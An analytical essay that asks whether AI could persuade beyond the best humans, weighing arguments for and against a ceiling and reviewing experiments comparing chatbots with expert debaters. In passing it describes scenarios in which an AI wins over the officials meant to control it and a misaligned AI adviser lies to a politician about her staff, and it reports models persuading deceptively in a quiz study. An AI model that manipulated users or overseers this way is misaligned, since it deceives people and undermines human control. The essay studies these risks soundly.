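# Could AI persuade beyond any human limit? The arguments from optimization and the arguments for a ceiling

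## What a ceiling on persuasion would be

Superpersuasion is persuasion clearly stronger than the best humans achieve. In debates about artificial intelligence, some writers expect machines to reach that level and others doubt that it exists. Both camps accept that people change one another's minds by talking, and that chatbots can now do it too. They disagree about how much more persuasive than the best human it is possible to be, and about whether a machine could get there by trying out far more messages than any person could. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, an article in Philosophy & Technology, argues that AI will far surpass human persuasive ability within our lifetimes.

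In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story of the near future in which an AI wins over the officials who are supposed to control it. They write that they are "intentionally not claiming that superintelligent AI can convince any human of anything". Their AI does ordinary lobbying and office politics, but much better than the best human lobbyist.

### What counts as persuasion

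Persuasion is changing what someone believes or chooses by communicating with them, without force, payment or drugs. *17.2 A Definition of Persuasion*, a section of an open university textbook, uses a similar definition from Richard Perloff, in which persuasion works through language and other symbols and takes place "in an atmosphere of free choice".

Suppose a lobbyist wants a councillor to vote for a new bridge. She can try to persuade him by showing him traffic figures or reminding him that his own voters sit in traffic every morning. She can also offer to back his library scheme in return (a trade), pay him (a bribe) or threaten to publish some old letters (blackmail). These may work better, but they aren't persuasion, because they change the consequences of his vote and leave his opinion of the bridge unchanged. Lies are harder to classify, but a forged traffic survey counts as persuasion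 because it influences the councillor through communication alone.

In everyday life, people mix persuasion with incentives. A car salesman offers a test drive as well as a pitch, and a mother who asks for flowers on Mother's Day will be sad if none arrive. Much of what looks like human persuasive skill may depend on being able to give or withhold something, and an AI without money, a body or a place in the listener's life starts with less of that ability.

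Many arguments about superpersuasion are really about this boundary. In *The Three AI Pills*, an essay on why people disagree about future AI, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he could not understand why anyone would expect advanced AI to stay unpersuasive. A commenter on the forum LessWrong offered an explanation from experience. For a year and a half, the commenter had believed that superpersuasion could not exist unless it meant hypnosis and drugs, because they were thinking of "just talking talking". They changed their mind when a friend pointed out that blackmail, bribery, deception, hypnosis and drugs all count.

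The commenter in that story accepted a wider use of a word but learned nothing new about listeners, so the story isn't evidence of how powerful talk is. A second commenter, who does believe in superpersuasion, rejected the wider use. He or she said that the claim was about talking, and that salesmen, politicians and cult leaders already show that talk can work surprisingly well on some people. The two commenters were now on the same side of the question but meant different things by the word.

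The prefix "super" also caused confusion. Later in the thread under *The Three AI Pills*, the first commenter admitted to having read it as the Jedi trick from *Star Wars*, in which a Jedi waves his hand, says one sentence and makes a guard forget what he is looking for. Under the narrow definition of persuasion and the modest definition of "super", superpersuasion means moving people clearly further than the best human communicators do, through communication alone. It does not require the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Experiments can at least begin to test whether superpersuasion in this sense is possible.

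### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

The persuasive effect of a message is the average difference in attitude or behaviour between people who got the message and a control group that did not. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used the standard method in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, for the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Afterwards they rated the proposal again.

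A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Two hundred people rate the statement "The city should build the bridge". A coin toss decides who chats with someone arguing for the bridge and who chats about gardening, and it happens to send 100 people to each. Both groups start at an average of 40. Afterwards the first group averages 52 and the gardening group 42. The persuasive effect is

52 − 42 = 10 percentage points,

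and not 12, because the gardening group drifted up by 2 points without hearing a word about bridges. Random assignment is what licenses the subtraction. With enough people, chance makes the two groups alike in everything except the conversation.

The ten-point average could have come about in many ways. All 100 people might have moved up by 10 points, or 20 people might have moved up by 50 while the other 80 didn't change. Or 60 people might have risen by 20, another 20 taken offence and fallen by 10, and the rest stayed the same, which also gives an average of (60 × 20 − 20 × 10) / 100 = 10. We can't fully tell from the experiment which of these happened, because each person was in only one of the two groups and nobody can observe what the same person would have said in the other. This matters for the debate about ceilings because, in the second case, some listeners are already open to very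 large effects that the average hides.

The number of people who change sides also depends on where they start. A rise of 10 points moves a group that starts at 45 across the midpoint, from opposition to support, but converts no one in a group that starts at 20. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, average effects on attitudes ranged from about 5 points for ordinary people to about 14 for AI, but 48% of initial opponents who talked with an AI ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24 to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Some of them would presumably have changed sides anyway. When the same team measured gifts to charity out of a £1 bonus, AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did, both because more people gave and because those who gave were more generous.

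The top of the measurement scale can be mistaken for a limit on persuasion. A person who starts at 95 can rise by at most 5 points, however persuasive the message. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants who started out fairly unsympathetic and 3.7 among those who started out fairly sympathetic. The researchers suspect that the lack of room at the top of the scale explains part of the difference.

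Campaigns and companies more often run an A/B test, an experiment that shows different messages to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. It need not include a control group. Suppose a charity emails version A to half its list and version B to the other half, and gets donations from 2% and 3%. The charity learns that B is the better email, but not how much either email affected donations, because it doesn't know how many people would have given without one.

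### Three different ceilings

People who say that persuasion has a limit may have any of three limits in mind.

The *observed human ceiling* is the strongest persuasive effect that anyone has measured or recorded for a human persuader in a given setting. In text chats of about 15 minutes between strangers, the best human group studied by Hackenburg and colleagues moved attitudes by 9.7 points. The group was made up of elite competitive debaters coached on the AI that had beaten them. This ceiling depends on who was tested. The researchers say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that the results may not apply to persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts. The ceiling could also differ for speech and face-to-face meetings.

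A higher standard is the best that *the combined strengths of all human persuaders* could achieve if each listener met the persuader and technique that worked best on them. Nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can send every persuader to every listener. It is still a human standard, because it includes only things that people can already do.

The *listener ceiling* is the strongest effect that any message at all could have on a given listener in a given setting, whoever or whatever finds the message. It depends on the listener and the setting, and the persuader's talent does not enter into it. Write H for the observed human ceiling, C for the combined one and L for the listener ceiling, with C and L averaged over the same group of listeners. Then

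H ≤ C ≤ L,

since the combined persuaders have every message that the best single persuader has, and the set of all possible messages includes everything any human could say.

The inequality gives the order but not the distances. In the text-chat experiments, AI passed H, reaching about 14 points compared with 9.7 for the coached debaters. L is therefore at least about 14 for those listeners in that setting, but the result doesn't show whether it is 15 or 50. A machine that beats every human champion could be close to the listener ceiling or far below it.

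An enthusiast may treat a win over human experts as a sign that no limit exists. Sceptics are prone to the opposite mistake, which *The Three AI Pills* describes well: they show that there is some upper bound, then argue as if they had shown that we are "at or near the upper bound". L has to be finite on a scale from 0 to 100.

The listener ceiling also depends on the setting, so a low ceiling for fifteen minutes of text from a stranger does not imply a low ceiling for a year of daily conversation with a trusted adviser. Mowshowitz expects a capable AI to choose its setting, and suggests that if persuasion needs a human presence, the AI can acquire one, at worst by telling a person what to say through an earpiece.

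### From the car salesman to the puppeteer

Researchers have measured only a narrow range of persuasion, mostly on policy opinions and small gifts. A forum writer's graded scale is useful for the wider range of claims and runs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| Below ordinary human | Convinces people of well-supported points, but does worse in general than a friend or a reasonably good salesman |
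| Ordinary human | Does as well as the best car salesman at the local dealership, or someone close to you who badly wants something |
| Charismatic leader | Matches the most persuasive people in history, and can give followers a new goal in life |
| Personalised mass leader | Does the same with very many people at once, choosing for each what that person finds most convincing |
| Hypnotic | Gets people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
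| Arbitrary control | Makes a person do anything the body is capable of, such as picking up an axe on hearing a certain noise |

The highest level of human persuasion in the historical record is that of the charismatic leader, though how much of any leader's success came from persuasion and how much from circumstance is debatable. Superpersuasion in general begins just above that level. In a narrower setting, such as a text chat about taxes, it begins just above the best human in that setting, which can be much lower on the scale. The scale's author would be surprised by persuasion beyond the level of the personalised mass leader.

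The argument for the top row is that any action a person can take presumably has some brain state that would produce it, so controlling the person means working out that state and bringing it about through words or sounds. Image-recognition software offers a partial precedent, since someone who knows all the internal numbers of such a program can make tiny changes to a picture that force a wrong answer. But nobody has the equivalent numbers for a brain. A conversation also carries little information to or from the listener, and behaviour, like the weather, may be too chaotic to steer for more than a moment. Intelligence does not automatically make up for such a limited exchange of information, just as a superhuman chess program allowed only half its pieces could well lose to a mediocre player.

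Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave the best-known statement of disbelief in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The host, Rob Wiblin, had just granted that manipulation has limits, though nobody knows exactly where they lie. Caplan replied that words don't work that way, and that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself".

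Caplan is very likely right, but his claim is very narrow. It allows the persuader ten words and one attempt, and the act it picks goes against almost everything the listener wants. Agreeing with him means rejecting arbitrary control, but it doesn't rule out any lower row of the table, and he supplied some evidence for those rows in the same interview. He estimated, from polls of his Twitter followers, that his book *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* had persuaded people to have some hundreds of children. The estimate is loose (Wiblin, who was expecting his first child, put the chance that the book had tipped him at 10 or 20%), but having a child is a major decision. Caplan also thought it very hard for a psychologically normal person to follow a slanted news source for long without picking up the slant. Words do seem able to change major decisions and beliefs when the persuader has a whole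 book or years of broadcasts.

### The routes up and the replies

People who expect AI to move up the scale describe four ways it could do so. An AI could build a detailed model of an individual listener and write for that person alone. It could test messages on a simulated audience, a set of AI models prompted or trained to react like particular people or groups, and keep whatever works. It could talk with someone for months without losing patience. And it could run A/B tests on very large numbers of real people. All four are ways of searching through possible messages, including those no human persuader has had time to try. None of them raises the listener ceiling for a fixed setting, but months of conversation are a different setting from a single chat, so the ceiling there may differ.

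*Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive*, a LessWrong post that takes the danger of AI persuasion seriously, concedes that human minds differ from one another, respond partly at random and reveal only part of what goes on in them. All three traits make a listener harder to model.

Two replies would hold even for a very able searcher. The first is that listeners compare what they hear with what they know and ask what the speaker stands to gain, so a message can take them only so far from what the evidence supports. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a related argument from a friend, that people, unlike software, adjust to new exploits, and that society pushes back against anyone who gathers power by them. It responds by pointing to historical figures who managed it anyway. The second reply is that search has diminishing returns. The best of a thousand messages may be only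 slightly better than the best of a hundred.

These replies are about different quantities. If listeners track the truth well, the ceiling L is itself low, at least for false or badly supported claims, and no amount of searching will raise it. Diminishing returns affect how much searching it takes to approach L, whatever its height, so a very high ceiling might exist but be out of reach of any search that anyone could run in practice.

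## From the best human persuaders to better ones

Years before anyone tested a chatbot against professional persuaders, writers on AI had a general argument that machines would overtake them. It doesn't depend on any particular way of finding messages. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Some people persuade far better than others.
2. Nothing shows that the best persuader anyone has observed is the best possible.
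3. A machine could combine the strengths of many persuaders, and add closer observation, more time to think and rehearsal.
4. So a machine could exceed them all.

The second premise is only that nobody has found a limit at the level of the best human persuader. This doesn't show that the limit is higher, so the argument depends on the third premise, which has to describe something that would persuade better.

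The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted social manipulation among the skills that could make an AI powerful in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, drew loosely on that book for his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He objected to picturing AIs as nerds, brilliant at technology and clueless about people. He wrote that persuasion, though different from mathematics, is still a skill, and that a mind far beyond ours might match or exceed the "charming sociopaths" who win followers without having normal emotions. He treated Hitler as a lower bound on what such a mind could do. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first-named author of *AI 2027*, made a milder forecast before that work. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, but thought that even software that made a person's requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

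### How much famous persuaders owe to skill

Alexander defended the argument at more length against the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that one could become a "super-Hubbard" whose cult would attract even people who normally want nothing to do with cults.

Alexander replied that Hubbard is nowhere near the top of the human scale and may only be the most successful leader whom people still call a cult leader. He ranked Hitler higher, because Hitler joined a party of 55 members and was ruling Germany within fifteen years. He ranked Muhammad higher still, calling him a genius at creating movements while expressly declining to call him manipulative. Muhammad began by converting his family and friends, and he died as the leader of Arabia. Alexander wrote that the level to worry about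 is the one above Muhammad's.

This ranking is based on outcomes, and skill at persuasion is only one possible cause of them. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, the political scientists Selb and Munzert (2018) tested the Hitler example by estimating how much his speeches from 1927 to 1933 raised support for his party at the polls. They picked this case because, if campaign speeches ever have large effects, these should have had them. They found that the speeches "had a negligible impact on the Nazis' electoral fortunes", except in the presidential runoff of 1932, which followed an unusually short and one-sided campaign. In explaining the party's rise, they give more weight to conditions such as weak state institutions and voters' alienation from the established parties.

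That weakens the example considerably, but not completely. Alexander's most striking stories are about people who met Hitler or heard him speak in person. In these stories, party colleagues notice that everyone he talks to begins to agree with him, and opponents who attend a speech out of curiosity leave as followers. A few devoted converts per speech wouldn't show up in election returns, and they may help a new movement more than a few thousand votes would. But there was no control group, and people have good reason to retell such stories about a man who later took over a country.

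A sceptic on LessWrong makes the same point about political talent in general, arguing that famous politicians rose to power once or twice and that there are no good examples of one person doing it repeatedly in different political environments. The sceptic also argues that beyond a fairly low level of skill, success in sales depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts, and that hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to.

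Luck could produce a record like that. Suppose 10,000 ambitious people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of rising to power, whatever they say. About ten will rise, and each of those would have the same 1 in 1,000 chance of doing it again somewhere else. But great skill could leave the same record. Hardly anyone who takes over a country then moves to another one and starts again, so the lack of repeat winners is weak evidence either way.

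Commenters answered the sceptic with Lyndon Johnson, whose political gifts Robert Caro documents in his biography. But Johnson is a doubtful example of persuasion, since he won many of his Senate votes by trading favours and applying pressure. Another defence of the great-persuader view starts from the dictators' own plans. Lenin and Hitler both wrote about what they meant to do years before they did it. Such explicit ambition is rare in the population and common among dictators, so it probably helped them, but it doesn't show that they could persuade people to give them power.

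Controlled experiments show more clearly that some people persuade better than others in equal circumstances, because random assignment rules out the explanation that they were just in the right place at the right time. In the text chats studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, coached elite debaters had about twice the effect of ordinary people.

### Whether the best human is near the limit

Alexander also replied to nostalgebraist that the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks nothing can be more persuasive than the best manipulator on record, and he had seen no evidence for such a limit. Socrates might have decided that it can't get colder than about 40°F (4°C), since that was probably as cold as Athens ever got. We now accept absolute zero, −273°C, as the real limit because careful experiments and a theory of heat established it. No comparable experiments or theory have established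 a limit on persuasion.

He is right about who bears the burden of proof. But the comparison can't show how far away the limit is, and it is convincing partly because it uses a case where the limit is very far away.

Alexander (2025) argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that it would be a "crazy coincidence" if the limit on charisma lay exactly where Bill Clinton is. He suggests that Clinton is at the far end of a bell curve of charisma, as the sprinter Usain Bolt is for running speed, and puts both at about six standard deviations above the average. On an exact bell curve, roughly one person in a billion is that far out, or about eight people alive today. How extreme the top person is then depends on how many people there are, not on a law of nature. If the laws of physics forbade anything from moving faster than 15 miles an hour, a crowd of good runners would all be stuck at 15 and nobody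 would stand out. Nature's actual speed limit is millions of times higher than Bolt's best speed.

The test for bunching is a good one, but it has to use the effects of persuasion and not the skill of persuaders. Skill can go on spreading out while its effects level off. Imagine that a persuader of skill s moves listeners by

20 × (1 − 0.5^s) points.

Skill 1 gives 10 points, skill 2 gives 15, skill 4 gives 18.75 and skill 8 gives about 19.9. Somebody with skill 8 would be exceptionally talented by any measure, but would beat somebody with skill 4 by little more than a point. An observer who ranked these people by charm or quickness would see no limit, even though the most skilled had nearly reached the limit on points.

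In text chats between strangers, AI was much more persuasive than the best human debaters. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, called the findings definitive. For this setting, the case that AI can surpass the best humans no longer depends on extrapolating from a bell curve of human ability.

Outside that setting, the comparison with Bolt has a more serious weakness. A car beats Bolt because it doesn't use legs. A machine can replace the speaker in a conversation but not the listener, and the limit on persuasion depends on the listener. We therefore can't use the gap between Bolt and the speed of light to estimate how much a person's views can change in an hour.

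The LessWrong sceptic has a positive case for a low limit too, based on the idea that each activity has its own skill ceiling. In tic-tac-toe the ceiling is very low. A bright child can learn to play without mistakes, and after that a superintelligence could do no more than draw with the child. Medicine and law are somewhere in the middle. Chess has a very high ceiling, and players can measure it with Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating into an expected result. A player who leads by d points should score, per game,

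1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. Chess has room for several steps of that size between a beginner and a world champion, with each player crushing the one below.

The sceptic thinks high ceilings are rare and occur mostly in formal systems with clear rules, objective measures of success and little noise. Persuasion has none of these, and people adapt to what persuaders do and resist when they notice hostile intent. Political forecasting is a related skill that researchers can measure. Most supposed experts in it aren't experts, and the best forecasters beat everyone else only over fairly short horizons.

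Noise makes it hard for both humans and machines to learn what persuades people, because a good message often fails and a poor one sometimes succeeds. But noise alone doesn't mean the ceiling is low. Poker is noisy and opponents adapt, yet strong players still win money from weak ones over thousands of hands. Similarly, a persuader who talks to a million people can benefit from an advantage too small to notice in any single conversation.

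One reply to the sceptic is that the claim holds for mass persuasion but not for persuading individuals. When everybody gets the same message, a few facts about the average listener capture most of what a persuader could use, so extra intelligence adds little. A persuader has far more to use with a single person, because much of what people have written is online and most people have preferences that conflict. A man may want to save for a house when he thinks about his children and want a sports car when he thinks about his age, and a persuader who knows this can choose which thought to bring up. People will probably always be inconsistent in this way, so this kind of persuasion will probably always have room to improve.

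Another commenter argued that success in almost every field correlates with general intelligence, even among the most able people, and took this as a sign that most fields have high ceilings. The sceptic replied that the correlation isn't that strong and varies by field, and that where outcomes are hard to predict, more intelligence would still help, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Both sides expect a smarter persuader to do better, but they disagree about how soon the gains become too small to matter.

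### Adding up the persuaders

Mowshowitz has given the fullest list of what a machine could add to human persuasion. He starts with an imitation of the best human persuaders, which must be possible in principle because those people exist. The machine would also notice and correctly interpret every small signal from the listener, think for as long as it liked before each reply, draw on a vast store of knowledge, and never make a stupid or emotional mistake. It could search through possible courses of the conversation by rehearsing them on simulated people. The result, he wrote, would be "a persuasion monster". He grants that how early in the development of AI such a system would arrive is a fair question. He also admits that the argument persuaded almost none of the doubters he tried it on at a conference.

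Most of the items on the list remove a human weakness, and it's hard to see how any of them could make a persuader worse. But how much they would help is an open question. A salesman who thinks of the perfect reply on the way home may have lost a sale by being slow, but nobody knows how often that happens.

Kokotajlo offered a reason to expect AI to become more than a human persuader with the flaws removed. Some strategies of persuasion may be like a complicated engine, which doesn't run at all until every part is right. A human persuader never has enough similar conversations to refine such a strategy. A system with records of millions of them might find that raising a particular topic, dropping it at the right moment and returning to it a week later works on a certain kind of listener. Kokotajlo invented the figures in his example, and he is guessing that such strategies exist.

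A second way to build a better persuader needs no new strategies. The LessWrong commenter who insisted that superpersuasion means talk alone described this approach in terms of a "convex hull". Most people are susceptible to some persuader, even though any one great persuader may fail with most people. An AI that could act as the right persuader for each listener would be superhuman, even if everything it did was something some human could do.

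Invented numbers show how large the gain could be. Here three persuaders each try to move three listeners, and the entries are percentage points.

| Persuader | Ana | Ben | Carl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preacher | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Professor | 0 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Comedian | 3 | 3 | 21 | 9 |
| Best match for each listener | 30 | 24 | 21 | 25 |

The best single persuader averages 10 points. Sending the preacher to Ana, the professor to Ben and the comedian to Carl gives 25.

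"Convex hull" is slightly the wrong name for this. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, and averaging persuaders gains nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each listener gets the preacher or the professor, the expected effects are 15, 12 and 3, which still average 10. No blend of this kind can have a higher average than the best persuader in it. The gain comes from matching. Write e(i, j) for the effect of persuader j on listener i. Then

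average over i of [max over j of e(i, j)] ≥ max over j of [average over i of e(i, j)].

The left side is the combined human ceiling and the right side is the best single persuader. They are equal only if one persuader does at least as well as all the others with every listener. The more listeners differ in whom they find convincing, the wider the gap. So this version of the argument requires that people differ a good deal and that a machine can tell which approach suits whom, but it requires no assumption about undiscovered messages.

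The argument also assumes that one machine could fill the role of every great persuader, and this is its weakest point. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander lists Clinton, Otto von Bismarck, Steve Jobs, Taylor Swift and the British political strategist Dominic Cummings, and says that a superintelligence could at the very least combine all their skills. But Bismarck had the Prussian state behind him, and fans who take Swift's advice have usually loved her songs for years. Fame in particular can't be copied on demand, because it depends on millions of people knowing the same face.

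Persuasion also depends on who is speaking. The same words have different effects when they come from a large, frightening man, a small child or a known machine. Daryl Davis, a Black American musician, befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan, and a number of them left it. His arguments probably mattered less than the fact that they enjoyed the company of a man they were supposed to despise. An AI could repeat everything Davis said but would lack the identity that made it persuasive. Some signals of trustworthiness also lose their value when a machine sends them. For example, a stranger who writes 600 thoughtful words in reply to a question has clearly made an effort, whereas a chatbot can produce them easily.

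Alexander gets around the AI's lack of a body by imagining it on a video call, with the face of the most attractive person you have ever seen. An avatar can also look different to each listener, which no human can. But it has no real past or reputation, so it works best with listeners who don't know or don't care that it isn't a person. The strengths that combine most easily are those in the words themselves, such as knowing the facts, choosing the right argument and keeping one's temper, while strengths that come from being a particular person may not combine at all.

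### Evolution shaped speakers and listeners

Natural selection gives sceptics two more arguments, one about people who talk and one about people who listen.

A LessWrong commenter tentatively suggested that AI will become superhuman at mathematics long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. For as long as humans have lived in groups, those who could win allies and mates by talking have probably left more children, while proving theorems brought little advantage. The human mind may therefore be far more highly tuned for persuasion than for mathematics, so it should be harder for a machine to beat humans at persuasion. The commenter worried that this argument might be wrong because language models could already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court.

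The argument may be right about the order of events, but it doesn't show that the best human is near the limit. Natural selection was limited to brains that a body could feed and a mother could give birth to, and to what one person can learn from a lifetime of conversation. It also favoured people who were more persuasive than their neighbours, which is a much lower standard than being as persuasive as possible. But AI's lead in text chats is only weak evidence against the argument, because people started typing to strangers too recently for evolution to have made anyone good at it.

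The version about listeners is stronger. Its careful form, given in a 2021 essay on persuasive AI, is that we shouldn't expect people to change their actions in important ways after short interactions with parties they don't trust. If there were an easy trick for talking people out of their food or land, strangers would have used it, those who fell for it would have left fewer descendants, and by now most people would be hard to fool. Psychologists call the mental checks that guard against such tricks epistemic vigilance.

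But selection can only build resistance to tricks that people have encountered. Our ancestors had no chance to evolve resistance to cheap sugar, and a message that only a machine's search could find would be just as new. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that no simple phrase or gesture will control a listener, since somebody would have found it by chance, but weaker reason to rule out long, elaborate messages that could do so and that no human could have composed.

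The other gap in the argument is the word "short". The same essay describes two tests of a persuasive AI that show how much depends on it. In the harder one, an ordinary person knows in advance that they will be talking to an AI with a simulated face, that it can fake realistic videos and that it may be lying. They can talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about a 50% chance that the person then trusts it above other sources of information for the next few days. In the easier test, a person can use an AI companion freely for some months. The AI passes if there is a 50% chance that they form an emotional bond with it and that it influences their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. The easier test mostly avoids the evolved suspicion of strangers that the harder one triggers, because after some months the AI is no longer a stranger.

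On this view, the time available for personal interaction limits human persuasion. Friends and partners probably shape people's views much more than advertisements do, although good data are hard to get. But friendship takes time, and a person who gave each listener an hour a week could fit only 40 into a full working week. AI companions, tutors and assistants don't have this limit, so they could have a very large effect on opinion even if they were no more persuasive per hour than a good friend. *Artificial Influence* (2023) similarly forecasts that increasingly humanlike AI systems may form ongoing relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result.

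The word "untrusted" matters as much as "short". *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI adviser has repeatedly been right, rather than the usual salesman working on a wary customer. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells her, falsely, that a long-serving human adviser is undermining her. She has every incentive to believe it, and the supporting reports on her desk come from staff who use the same AI. The false claim is only a little stranger than the true ones she has learned to accept, and the post doesn't suggest that the AI could convince her that 1 + 1 = 3.

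The story about the politician is made up, and it assumes an AI that is extremely capable and willing to deceive. The AI's success also depends less on eloquence than it first seems, because a human adviser with the same record could probably get away with the same lie. The AI therefore needn't be more persuasive than the best human adviser. But human advisers that good are rare and each works for one politician, while the same AI could advise a whole parliament.

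## How AI came to out-persuade expert humans

For a few years, AI seemed to have caught up with human persuaders and then stopped. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports an experiment with 4,955 people in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote messages on divisive US political issues that rivalled those of human persuasion experts and beat them on some issues. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B held 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters, won 51.2% of them and came sixth of the 21 contestants. The raters picked a winner and scored the quality of the arguing, which doesn't show whether their own views changed.

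*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average, though results varied widely between studies. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes most of this variation to the model used, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

### Larger models and single messages

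AI companies had made their models more capable partly by making them larger, with more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). If persuasiveness grew with size in the same way, parity with humans would not last long. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this from April and May 2024. The 24 models included two leading commercial ones of unknown size, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and the rest ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, 720 in all. Nearly 26,000 American adults each read one AI message, one human message or nothing before giving an opinion.

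A model of average size moved its readers by 5.77 points. Making a model k times larger added

1.26 × ln(k) points,

so doubling the size added about 0.9 points and a tenfold increase about 2.9. Each further point therefore needs a much larger model than the last one did. One model with only 7 billion parameters did about as well as Claude 3 Opus, and none of the 24 was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

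A logarithm never stops rising, so this formula implies no ceiling, though each further gain takes a larger increase in model size. An S-shaped curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better. On that curve, a model of 30 trillion parameters would gain only 1.25 points over one of 300 billion, the size the researchers assumed for the commercial models. On a power law, which fitted a little worse but not by enough to rule it out, the gain could be as much as 5 points.

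The researchers also found a likely reason for the levelling off. They scored every message on whether it was legible, stuck to the topic and argued for the correct side. Small models often failed at this, while the largest got full marks. After adjusting for these scores, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of model size. If size helped by raising these scores, making the largest models even bigger would add little, because they already had the maximum score.

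These results came from single short messages to strangers, written by models that nobody had trained to persuade. The researchers warned that longer conversations might bring out abilities that a 200-word text could not.

### Contests with paid and expert persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reported an early sign that AI could out-persuade humans. Quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, that pushed them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned extra money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the answer they were pushed toward 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human.

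Accuracy is the better measure, because many people would have picked the right answer without being persuaded. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when persuading truthfully and lowered it by 15.1 when persuading deceptively, while human persuaders raised and lowered it by 7.8. But a second model, DeepSeek v3, roughly tied with the humans overall, and both models' lead over them shrank as the quiz went on.

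From October 2025 to May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran text-chat experiments that set AI against much stronger opponents. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders were six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, prompted to rely on information. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

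Ordinary online workers provided the baseline. The second group was roughly the best tenth of 1,154 such workers, selected through a four-round knockout tournament over three weeks. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten British policy proposals that every group argued for and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best tournament winner, debater and canvasser each received £1,000.

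| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Adding the last two columns gives an AI effect of about 13 points in every row. In the two studies without canvassers, AI averaged 13.9. AI was ahead on all ten issues, and its lead was larger among people who knew little about the issue beforehand (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

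To help the debaters catch up, the researchers then brought 43 of them back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each study, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

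No individual human matched AI either. The researchers made 318 estimates for 275 people (each coached debater has one from before the coaching and one from after). None exceeded AI's 13.9 points, and the highest was 9.9. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even 25 conversations give a very noisy average, so the statistical method pulls each person's result toward the average of his or her group. In a simple version of the method, the weight on the person's own results is

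τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where τ is the spread of true skill within the group, σ is the spread in how individual listeners respond, and n is the number of conversations. The researchers put τ at about 0.7 points across the groups. If σ were 20 points, an invented but reasonable figure, a debater with 25 conversations would get a weight of 0.49 / (0.49 + 16), or 3%. The top estimate of 9.9 is indeed almost the same as the coached debaters' average of 9.7. One extraordinary persuader could have gone unnoticed.

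A second analysis did not pull the estimates toward the group average. In it, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI when each was tested on its own. If everyone had been exactly as good as AI, chance would have produced about 16, so people at AI's level must have been rare or absent in these groups. If the 0.7 figure is right, a coached debater would have to be six standard deviations above the group's average to match AI, which is how exceptional Alexander thinks Bill Clinton is.

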